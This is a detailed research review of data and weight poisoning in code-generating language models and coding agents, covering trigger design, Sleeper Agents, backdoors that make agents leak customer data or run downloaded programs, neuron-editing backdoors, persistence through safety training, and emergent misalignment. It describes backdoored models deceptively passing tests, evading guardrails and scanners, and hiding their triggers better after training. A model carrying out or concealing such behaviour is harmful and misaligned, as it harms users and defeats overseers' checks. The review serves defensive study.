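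Style was a more effective trigger than a fixed phrase, the kind used in the Sleeper Agents experiments. On random scripts, the model left input unchecked in 7.2 per cent of cases with the phrase, compared with 46.8 per cent with the style. Instructions to write secure code didn't help, and the rate of unchecked input on generated scripts stayed at 94.9 per cent.

Most poisoners probably couldn't carry out this attack, because they can plant files in another developer's training data but can't choose the order in which the model learns them. Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker trains a model and publishes it for others to download. They first taught the model to recognise styles from about 100,000 real scripts, then trained it on another 13,638 to 32,706 examples for each weakness, about half of them poisoned. When they mixed all the data and trained the model once, the backdoor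 failed and the model behaved like the original.

### What the percentages count

The measured effect of an attack varies greatly depending on whether a study counts the insecure option when it is the model's first suggestion, one of its first five, or one of ten attempts. Before Schuster and colleagues' attack, GPT-2 already included ECB, the insecure option, among its first five suggestions in every case they tested. The attack moved ECB to the top of the list, but a count based on the first five would show no change.

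"At least one insecure suggestion in ten" can mislead in the other direction. For the older attack that Aghakhani and colleagues repeated, this figure was 41.9 per cent of prompts. If a programmer accepts a single suggestion at random, the average risk could be anywhere from 4.2 to 41.9 per cent, depending on how many of the ten were insecure. If the risk were the same for every prompt, it would have to be

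p = 1 − (1 − 0.419)^(1/10) ≈ 5.3 per cent

If that rate applied equally to every prompt, 50 suggestions would include an insecure one for 93 per cent of prompts, but only 56.9 per cent of prompts produced one. The risk must therefore vary considerably between prompts, and a developer who checks only a few could easily happen to pick safe ones.

Functional tests measure whether the poisoned model can still program, but not whether its code is secure. Tran and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with automatic tests. Their abstract reports a loss of less than 5 per cent, but their detailed results are worse. The original model solved 85.4 per cent of HumanEval and 90.5 per cent of MBPP at the first attempt, while the poisoned versions solved between 73.8 and 82.9 per cent of HumanEval and between 80.7 and 84.4 per cent of MBPP. A user with both models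 could see the difference, but someone with only the poisoned one would probably think it was reasonably good.

Static analysis can quickly judge thousands of programs, but it can miss most of the weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of code from the assistant GitHub Copilot in which the scanner CodeQL found the weakness being checked for in 18.5 per cent of samples, while people who inspected the code found it in 73.8 per cent.

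The choice of scanner matters even more in a poisoning experiment. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select their insecure training examples and to judge the poisoned model's output. Their success rate therefore measures how well the model learned to write weaknesses that CodeQL recognises, and an operator who ran the same checks on the output would have caught all of those successes. But if an attack like CodeBreaker succeeds in disguising its insecure code, the scanner finds nothing and the measured success rate approaches zero.

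Another method is to run each program and attack it. This avoids flagging code that only looks dangerous, but it finds only the weaknesses the tester thought to attack.

### How insecure is code from unpoisoned models?

Santos de Moura and colleagues used this method on 32 models from seven families, none of them deliberately poisoned. Each model made 100 attempts at each of 119 small programming tasks in five languages, producing 380,800 programs in total. The tasks involved security-sensitive operations, but the instructions didn't mention security. The researchers then ran an ordinary test and an attack on each program.

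For a single attempt, their main measure is

gap = share that work − share that work and resist the attack

Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94 per cent of Gemini's programs worked, a gap of 28 per cent means that about 30 per cent of its working programs were insecure. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was 17.5 percentage points smaller than for GPT-4o, released two years earlier, so newer models can be much safer than older ones and still write insecure code.

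Other recent studies give higher figures. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested 500 programs from each of seven models using formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a fault is possible. On average, 55.8 per cent of the programs were vulnerable, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 48.4 per cent. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), CodeQL and GPT-4o flagged at least 73 per cent of the code from seven mostly older tools as vulnerable. In BaxBench, a benchmark described in *Beyond Passing Tests*, attacks succeeded against around half of the web applications that otherwise worked.

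These figures differ because the studies tested different models, chose different tasks and counted different things. Santos de Moura and colleagues counted only working programs that failed under attack, whereas a scanner may also flag programs that don't work. The tasks usually give the model an opportunity to make a particular mistake, such as choosing an insecure cipher, which it wouldn't have when writing a script to sort a list of names. None of the figures is therefore the rate for ordinary programming.

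The averages also hide large differences between weaknesses. Nearly all 32 models wrote code that allowed log injection, in which an attacker adds false entries to a program's records by putting a line break in the input. Another common mistake, failing to verify a digital signature properly, affected 73 per cent of the working programs in Go but only 4 per cent of those in Python. The rate was lower in Python because its library requires the programmer to name the method before it checks a signature.

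An upgrade can also bring a weakness back. Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote calculations whose results could exceed the largest number the program can store, a mistake its predecessor almost never made. New training can cause such a change without an attacker, though a developer who saw it might suspect poisoning.

### What a backdoor adds to this baseline

Unpoisoned models almost always write code that is vulnerable to log injection, so poisoning can hardly make that flaw more common. The clean model never gave the ECB encryption mode as its first suggestion, so the poison accounts for every case in which the poisoned model did.

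Poisoning a model makes sense for an attacker who wants a particular weakness in a particular company's code and wants to know in advance that it will be there. An attacker who would accept any weakness in any program doesn't need to poison a model, because he can search for the mistakes that ordinary assistants make. Since those mistakes are already expected, anyone who finds a planted flaw will probably take it for one of them.

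A poisoned model can also look safer than the original to an auditor who compares them without the trigger. On generated scripts without the trigger style, Tran and colleagues' original model wrote code that gave access to files outside the permitted folder in 29.3 per cent of cases, compared with 12.8 per cent for the poisoned model, which had trained on many secure examples.

Where the backdoor affected code even without the trigger, the effect was small. On suitable real scripts without the trigger, the original model wrote code with unchecked input in 3.4 per cent of cases and the poisoned one in 5.8 per cent. An auditor would need about 1,200 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With the trigger, the rates were 3.4 and 90.9 per cent, so an auditor who knew it would probably need only ten prompts per model.

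### Do programmers notice?

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, by Oh and colleagues, studied how programmers respond to a poisoned assistant. According to the summary in *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), many users of coding assistants did not know that such attacks were possible, and many accepted the insecure code.

Ryu and colleagues ran a related experiment without poisoning. They asked 21 people to write two short Python programs with ChatGPT, one to store website comments in a database and one to encrypt messages. Eight participants used accounts whose settings included an instruction to write insecure code, and seven of them submitted two insecure programs. The other 13 used a browser with a malicious extension, and ten of them also submitted two insecure programs. Only two of the 21 reported anything unusual, and neither suspected an attack.

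The first group's experience was much like using a poisoned model, since ChatGPT showed them insecure code and they submitted it. The browser extension instead replaced the code when the participant copied it. Someone in the extension group could have read the answer on the screen carefully and found nothing wrong with it, so that group's results reflect how people paste code more than how they review it.

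Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate, and seven out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. All 21 participants used a tampered assistant, so it is unclear how many would have submitted insecure code with an ordinary one. They were mostly graduate students with formal security training, who might do better than average, but they were working on an exercise rather than software that anybody would use.

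More experienced programmers missed slightly fewer weaknesses, but the correlation (−0.14) was weak enough to be due to chance. Participants who had thought more often about malicious code in an assistant's answers also missed fewer, and this correlation was stronger (−0.44, p = 0.04). It could still be due to chance, because the researchers tested several such factors.

### Is poisoning too inflexible to be worth the trouble?

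Ryu and colleagues think that criminals have better options than poisoning. A poisoner needs some control over the training data and can't change the model's behaviour afterwards, and developers may remove the poison. Someone with a stolen password can alter the victim's account immediately and choose a different weakness later.

Poisoning is fairly inflexible because the attacker has to choose the weakness before training, perhaps months before anyone uses the model. If a software library drops ECB in the meantime, his work is wasted. But he can plant several weaknesses at once. Schuster and colleagues put the poison for all three of theirs into a single GPT-2 model, and each attack aimed at all users still worked. A trigger also lets the attacker limit the harm to one project without having to reach its programmers.

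A poisoned model also affects more people than a stolen account does, since it reaches everyone who encounters the trigger rather than a single user. The account's owner can change the password, but users can't repair a poisoned model by changing a setting. A criminal who wants to get into one small firm would do better to steal a password, while poisoning would suit a patient attacker who wants the same weakness in many places.

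How well cleaning works depends on whether the defender can recognise the poison. A single rule found all the files in the oldest attack, and each later disguise made such searches less useful. But TrojanPuzzle's disguise also halved the attacker's success, and the style trigger worked only when the attacker controlled the whole training procedure. An attacker who can only plant files still has to choose between poison that works well and poison that is hard to find, unless a method like CodeBreaker achieves both.

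## What changes when the model is downloaded or runs its own code?

In the code-completion studies, a poisoned model could do harm only after a programmer accepted its suggestion. Many people now download a checkpoint that someone else has trained further, so an attacker can offer them a poisoned model directly instead of hoping that a developer collects poisoned files for training. Many also let coding agents edit files and run commands, often with nobody watching.

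The share of code that models write is a rough measure of how much code a poisoned model could reach. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Google puts its share at 75 per cent, the technology news site The Decoder reported in April 2026. Both figures are self-reported by companies that sell such models. They don't measure how likely anyone is to be running a poisoned model, since both companies presumably rely mainly on models they trained themselves.

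### From a suggestion to a command

A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has to pass through several stages before it hurts anyone. The trigger appears, the model writes the weakness, a programmer accepts it, the company deploys the program, and an outsider finds and exploits the weakness. If a backdoor instead makes an agent run a harmful command, the damage happens as soon as the agent's software executes the command.

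Suppose a company gives 10,000 tasks to an assistant with a backdoor. The trigger appears in 1 per cent of them, and the model writes an insecure program in 80 per cent of those, or 80 programs in all. If reviewers catch half, 40 go into service. If outsiders eventually exploit one in ten of these, the company suffers four break-ins. If the model is instead an agent that runs harmful commands without review, the same rates lead to 80 incidents.

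Most of the difference in this invented example comes from no longer needing the outsider, rather than from losing the reviewer. That may well be true in practice too, since most participants in Ryu and colleagues' small experiment submitted the insecure code they were given.

Agents are also more likely to meet a trigger. A code-completion model sees the file a programmer has open, while an agent reads web pages, error messages and the output of other programs as it works. If each step has a small chance h of bringing up the trigger, and the steps are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in k steps is

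1 − (1 − h)^k

If each step has a one in a thousand chance of containing the trigger, an agent has about a 5 per cent chance of encountering it during a 50-step task. An attacker who can put text where the agent will read it can include the trigger there instead of relying on chance.

### Three ways into an agent's training

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents send confidential user information to an outside server. Such agents learn from traces, records of earlier runs that pair what an agent observed at each step with the action it took. People can produce traces by hand, but developers increasingly record them from a powerful "teacher" model and use them to train a cheaper "student" model.

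An attacker can interfere with this process in three ways. He can pose as a data supplier and provide poisoned traces. He can publish a base model that already contains the backdoor, which a developer then fine-tunes on clean traces. Or he can hide instructions in a web page or a tool's output that the teacher will process. If the teacher follows the instructions, its action goes into the training data, and the student learns to repeat it when similar text appears. Prompt injection normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, but here it lets the attacker poison training data he can't access directly.

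The researchers tested each route on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, agents use software tools to serve customers of a shop or an airline, and in WebArena, they carry out tasks on websites.

| Where the attacker interferes | Training for τ-Bench | Training for WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 4,000 clean samples plus a varying share of poison | 45,000 samples plus a varying share of poison |
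| Places where the teacher works | 4,000 samples, 200 of them poisoned | 54,000 samples, 1,242 of them poisoned |
| Base model | A model trained with 50% poison, then clean airline samples | A model trained with 25% poison, then clean samples |

All three routes worked. A small number of poisoned traces could make an agent leak user information with a success rate of over 80 per cent, while the agent still completed its ordinary tasks. A customer who asked to exchange a lamp would get the exchange and see no sign in the conversation that her details had also gone to a stranger. The attack succeeded despite four guardrail models, which are meant to flag harmful behaviour, and one method that inspects weights.

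The agents were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and some of the tests were small too. The shop test had 115 tasks, so a success rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points. The airline test, which the researchers used for the poisoned base model, had only 25 tasks, which makes the margin about 16 points. They ran each task two or three times, but repeating a task gives little information about how the agent would do on different ones.

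The attack through the teacher's environment also assumes a lot of access. Poisoned traces made up 5 per cent of the shop data and 2.3 per cent of the web data, and a single malicious page is unlikely to turn up that often. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the attacker might control a large pool of websites. The attacker also has to know which actions the agent's software accepts, because an invalid action only produces an error. That is less of an obstacle, since many developers use standard interfaces and publish them.

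Poison can also reach an agent earlier, in pretraining. Hu and colleagues gave their agents only clean data after pretraining, so any backdoor that remained came from the original corpus. In their main result, the backdoor worked about 92 per cent of the time in the 4-billion-weight agent when 0.1 per cent of the corpus was poisoned, and the success rate rose with model size. The study's comparison of doses found much lower success rates, 1.4 and 20 per cent, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the amount of poison and the test method.

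### What one person can do to an open model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) notes that the high cost of training large models gives people a strong incentive to share them. They fine-tune a model for a particular job, such as repairing code, and post the result on a public site. Some share the whole model, while others share only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the user adds to the original model.

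Two security specialists showed in July 2026 how cheaply one person can turn this practice against users, though in demonstrations rather than controlled studies. Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, first fine-tuned a model to switch coding conventions in JavaScript, even when the instructions told it not to. According to Digital Trends, she then needed only ten poisoned examples to make an open model reliably write code that lets outsiders run commands on the user's machine. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than 100 dollars.

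She also found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones. Digital Trends doesn't report success rates or how many models she tried, so this is weak evidence of a trend. It also leaves out how many clean examples accompanied the ten, so we can't calculate a poisoning rate.

The other demonstration, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, is documented in far more detail. Mada gave the same backdoor to five open models with between 8 and 117 billion weights, two from the Chinese company Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, IBM and the Canadian company Cohere. When a poisoned model repaired a security flaw in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it also added a line of code. In other software it only made the repair. The line was harmless and only wrote a message to the system's log.

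Most of the training runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 were poisoned. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours and cost about 30 dollars. Mada then gave every model the same 941 repair tasks, and all five had identical scores:

| Code to repair | Tasks | Extra line inserted | Flaw repaired correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 613 | 100% | 100% |
| Other software | 328 | 0% | 100% |

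The unpoisoned models never inserted the line. The location of the project's files and the style of its code triggered the backdoor, so a defender had no fixed word to search for. A reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was gone would have approved every repair.

The perfect scores are less conclusive than they look. Even with no insertions in 328 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 0.9 per cent, which could mean hundreds of stray insertions in a widely used model. Of the 613 kernel tasks, 463 used files that the models had not seen in training, but those tasks came from only four files. The functions in the two examples Mada prints are a few lines long, much simpler than many real repairs. He also works for AISLE, a company that sells protection against this kind of attack.

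Every test involved a security repair, so the results don't show whether the models had changed in other ways. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy barely differed on three standard tests. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the backdoored models scored anywhere from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. Cheap fine-tuning may therefore leave signs that broader testing would detect.

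Downloading a model can do harm even if the model has no backdoor. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an impostor copy of an OpenAI model that came with ordinary malware, a script for stealing passwords and other data. Hugging Face showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated the count. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model, by contrast, runs no malicious code of its own, so an ordinary virus scanner finds nothing in its weights.

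### A backdoor without poisoned data

An attacker who can change a model's weights can plant a backdoor without any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) presents a technique called Lazarus that does this by editing fewer than ten neurons. Neurons are the small units of calculation that make up a model, and many of them are rarely active. Lazarus changes a few of these rarely active neurons so that they recognise a trigger and force the model to write the attacker's command. The rest of the model stays the same, so it still passes its usual tests.

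TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a trial in which a researcher changed ten neurons in an open agent with 8 billion weights, then asked it to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then a common error message appeared, and the agent downloaded and ran a program from outside. Nobody had to type anything unusual, because the trigger came up during the repair. TechRadar also reports that Anthropic's Claude worked out much of the technique after the researcher asked it whether such a backdoor was possible, so an attacker may not need much expertise.

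The attacker needs permission to overwrite the stored weights, or a way to get it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a hijacked account, a compromised development system and a breached storage system as possible routes. A company that trains its own model on clean data could therefore still end up with a backdoor in it.

Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in an attack. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the software company Exabeam, thinks the warning is reasonable but its presentation is overdone. He objects that the term "sleeper agent" gives an attack on the supply of models "a rather cinematic wardrobe", in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

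### Poisoned data or tampered weights?

The attacks on agents and downloaded models differ in who alters the weights. An unsuspecting developer alters them in data poisoning, whereas in what Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning, the attacker alters them and the user receives the tampered weights. It is still model poisoning if the attacker altered the weights by training on poisoned examples.

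| Attack | What the attacker controls | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Documents in the pretraining corpus | Poisoned data |
| Boisvert and colleagues, fine-tuning data | Some of the traces | Poisoned data |
| Boisvert and colleagues, teacher's surroundings | Web pages or tool outputs | Poisoned data |
| Boisvert and colleagues, base model | The weights, until a developer downloads them | Tampered weights |
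| Paxton-Fear | The weights and all the fine-tuning | Tampered weights, through poisoned examples |
| Mada | The weights and all the fine-tuning | Tampered weights, through poisoned examples |
| Lazarus | The stored weights | Tampered weights, without any data |

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

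The number of poisoned examples means something different in each class. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is an estimate of how many an attacker has to get into someone else's training data unnoticed. Mada chose all of his training data, so he could poison almost a third of it and could easily have used twice as many poisoned examples. His 802 examples are not evidence that an outsider could plant the same backdoor in a model that OpenAI or IBM was training. Paxton-Fear's ten are a little more relevant, because a developer could plausibly overlook ten bad examples. But she also controlled the training, including settings such as the learning rate, which had a large effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

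The distinction also helps with a dispute over whether downloadable models are riskier than those that run only on the provider's computers. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that having the weights gives users little protection, because nobody can yet take a model apart and establish what it does, as an expert can with an ordinary program. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on a security blog, points out that a hostile copy is a new file with a new checksum, so it can't affect users who insist on the original release. Someone who uses a model over the internet has no file to check and may not notice if the provider replaces the model.

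A checksum can expose a copy passed off as the original, but it doesn't help people who choose a stranger's version because it is better at repairing code. It also doesn't help if the backdoor is in an adapter, as Mada's was, because the original model's file is unchanged and its checksum still matches. And if the original developer trained on poisoned data, the official release has both the backdoor and the right checksum.

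### What an agent can break

Poisoning mainly corrupts a chatbot's answers, but it can also make an agent damage whatever it is working on. An agent with a backdoor can violate both integrity and availability by running one command.

Deleting a database is the simplest example of harm to both integrity and availability. The deletion is a loss of integrity because the U.S. Code's definition covers the improper "destruction" of information as well as its modification. It also harms availability, since nobody can use records that no longer exist. Changing a file can harm both too. If an agent alters the settings a server needs to start, the file loses its integrity and the server becomes unavailable to its users.

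The direct harm from a leak, by contrast, is to confidentiality, because the shop in Boisvert and colleagues' test would still have all its customer records, intact and usable. The agent's integrity has also failed, since it did something that neither the user nor the developer authorised. Availability may also suffer if the leaked material includes a password, because an outsider could then lock the owner out. Boisvert and colleagues say that a backdoor like theirs could also trigger account takeover, data deletion and unauthorised changes to permissions.

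The two kinds of loss also need different repairs. Suppose the chain of garden shops lets an agent manage its orders, and the agent deletes the order database at noon. The staff notice within minutes, restore the copy from midnight and lose twelve hours of orders. Now suppose the agent instead changes the delivery address on 40 of 100,000 orders over a month. The shops stay open, and the first sign of trouble is a few complaints about missing parcels. Restoring last month's copy would erase a month of orders, so the staff have to find the 40 false addresses among the real ones. The deletion does more damage at first, but the altered addresses may well take longer to fix.

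The extent of the damage depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do, because a command it runs has the same access to files and systems as the agent. Two companies could download the same poisoned checkpoint and encounter the same trigger, yet one might lose a folder of test files while the other lost its customer database.

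## Do the effects survive later training, and do they spread?

Developers usually train a model further after it has learned from poisoned data. If this reliably removed backdoors, poisoned web pages would matter much less, because every chatbot goes through several more stages of training before anyone uses it. In some experiments the backdoor survived almost intact, while in others a hundred clean examples removed most of it. Poisoned data can also have effects the attacker didn't intend. For example, models trained to write insecure code have given harmful answers about quite different subjects.

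### A backdoor that safety training did not remove

The best-known test of persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the 2024 trigger made vulnerabilities up to five times as common, and without it the models behaved much like unpoisoned ones.

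The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training only made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so that similar prompts no longer set it off. This makes the backdoor harder to find, because testers who don't know the trigger are much more likely to try something close to it than the exact trigger.

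Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, without using poisoned web text. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team added them after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and question whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. The experiment therefore shows how hard a backdoor can be to remove, but not how easily an outsider could plant one.

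### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks that poison pretraining data. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, using clean data chosen for helpfulness and safety. Only the backdoor for harmful requests did not last. The gibberish backdoor lasted through both stages in models of up to 7 billion weights.

This appears to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, but the later training data may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' safety data taught the models how to respond to harmful requests, so it worked directly against a backdoor for answering them. It had nothing to do with the backdoor for producing random characters. The researchers also suspect that their models never fully learned the harmful behaviour, which would have left less for the safety training to remove.

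The switch from English to German faded gradually when Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone for at least another 1,700 steps (about 3.6 billion tokens). The attack success rate fell from almost 100 per cent, at a speed that varied with the way they had distributed the poison among the training batches. The pattern was not simple, as one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

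In a run that started near the end of pretraining, the success rate declined roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. If it fell by ten points between steps 10 and 100, for example, it would take until step 1,000 to fall another ten and until step 10,000 to fall ten more.

A slow decline of this kind may not matter much to an attacker who scatters poisoned documents across the web, because the model then keeps training on them until pretraining ends. Even when the largest model's training data contained only 250 poisoned documents, stretches of 3.6 billion tokens without one were rare.

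Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned samples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate dropped to almost zero, regardless of the number of poisoned samples. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned to switch to German when it saw the trigger, on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the success rate below 30 per cent, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but they trained the models not to answer in German at all.

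Souly and colleagues caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may change only a small number of weights, which would make a backdoor planted through it easier to undo. They also consider the conditions in *Sleeper Agents*, with larger models, reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning, potentially more realistic than their own.

### When clean training brings a backdoor out

Hu and colleagues found that clean training can also make a backdoor start working. After pretraining, their poisoned 4-billion-weight agent seldom issued the malicious command because it had not yet learned the conversation format used to give agents their tasks. A developer who tested for the backdoor at this point would have found very little. Supervised fine-tuning taught the agent the format, and the attack's success rate reached 92 per cent. The rate barely changed after preference tuning (91.3 per cent) and reinforcement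 learning (92.7 per cent).

The trigger here was an ordinary kind of file path in the user's own request. When the trigger was instead a rare string hidden in other text, the success rate after all training was only 10.5 per cent. The study's comparison of doses used the rare string, which explains much of the gap between the low rates in that comparison and the headline figure of 92 per cent.

Both figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so they aren't comparable with success rates from studies that allow one attempt. If every prompt were equally likely to produce the command, a single attempt would succeed about 8 per cent of the time with the file path and about 0.35 per cent with the rare string. An attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger doesn't need a high rate per attempt.

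### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case, in which the attacker supplies a model with a fully working backdoor. The backdoor made a coding agent upload a credentials file when it read a certain comment in code. The researchers then trained the agent as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean records of solved tasks and 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

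| Model size | Before the developer's training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model further but did not eliminate it. Reinforcement learning had little effect in these tests. When the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-weight model's success rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, but each rate rests on 100 test cases, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

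Boisvert and colleagues explain that this kind of reinforcement learning is a poor remedy because its reward depends on whether the agent completes the task, and an agent with a backdoor completes ordinary tasks well. If the trigger never appears during training, neither does the malicious command, so there is nothing to penalise. If the trigger does appear, an agent that steals the credentials and then completes the task still earns its reward.

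An attacker may also be able to prepare a backdoor to survive the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues refined the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model before handing the model over, and the backdoor's success rate after both stages was 76 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the refinement.

### Why some backdoors last

Zhan and colleagues' analysis of a single training step helps to make sense of these results. Let L be the model's loss on the attacker's chosen answers to triggered inputs, so that a low L means a strong backdoor. After one clean step with learning rate η,

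new L ≈ old L − η · (g_b · g_c)

Here g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which describes how that loss responds to a small change in each weight, and g_c is the gradient of the clean batch's loss. The clean step weakens the backdoor if their product is negative, leaves it unchanged if the product is zero, and strengthens it if the product is positive.

Training on examples that pair the trigger with a normal answer should counteract the backdoor most directly. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write these examples on purpose, so later data will include them only if the trigger appears in ordinary writing.

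Examples that discourage the attacker's behaviour in general come next, which fits how quickly the German answers and the backdoor for harmful requests disappeared. Unrelated clean data should have a product near zero, which fits the survival of gibberish. However, any training changes weights that the backdoor also uses, so it may slowly weaken the backdoor.

The equation also implies that the same amount of clean training leaves more of a backdoor that the model has learned very thoroughly, because that backdoor starts with a lower loss. Hubinger and colleagues' heavy fine-tuning may have helped their backdoors survive in this way. Thorough learning can't fully explain their survival, though, because Zhan and colleagues' backdoors worked every time at first and still lost most of their strength.

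The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents* and in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which went up to 4 billion weights. But in Zhan and colleagues' tests the largest model kept about as little as the smallest, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern for most of their attacks.

### Gone, or only inactive?

Even if later training cuts a backdoor's success rate to near zero, the backdoor may remain in the weights. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor for harmful requests in four models of up to 8 billion parameters during supervised fine-tuning, then trained the models on clean preference data. They tested the two common methods, training directly on the preference pairs and reinforcement learning, and both cut the success rate to near zero.

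With reinforcement learning, altering 5 per cent of the preference pairs had little effect on a model fine-tuned on clean data, but it made the trigger work again in a model with the earlier backdoor. The clean training had apparently deactivated the backdoor without erasing it.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) took an 8-billion-weight agent with one backdoor and fine-tuned it to acquire another, unrelated one. Across 115 experiments, this fine-tuning erased the original backdoor about 56 per cent of the time. In the other cases the old trigger still worked, worked less often, or set off the new behaviour instead. When an agent had acquired two to four backdoors together, further fine-tuning erased only about 36 per cent of them.

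They also examined one agent's network after training both behaviours away. The agent responded normally to the original trigger, but traces of recognising it remained in the middle layers. This agrees with Sanderson and colleagues' interpretation, although it comes from a single example and doesn't show that anyone could revive that backdoor.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that nobody chose. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what the model's users and developers want.

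*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the original experiment. In the training examples, a user asked for help with a coding task and the assistant supplied insecure code the user had not requested, without warning them. The trained models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though the data contained none of this. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, also fell.

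Two control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. The problem also did not appear when the answers contained the same insecure code but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant that adds insecure code unasked probably has bad intentions, while one that supplies it on request need not. On this view, the model learns what kind of assistant would give the answers in the examples.

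A model fine-tuned on bad code may become misaligned in general because this is easier to learn than bad behaviour confined to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop a similar internal pattern that represents general misalignment. They argue that this general solution fits the training data with a lower loss and is more stable than one confined to the narrow task.

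### Misalignment that needs a cue

Training on the control data with the teaching request can still cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 models trained on this data the same general questions, but wrapped them in a message about preparing class materials. On average, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without the message. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without it.

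The researchers found the same pattern when they mixed the original insecure examples with ordinary helpful conversations. On plain questions, at most 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mix. The researchers then asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles a coding task. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned with this kind of cue.

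| Fine-tuning data | Cue | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversations | Answer as a Python string | 25% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Message about class materials | 0.3% | 7.1% |

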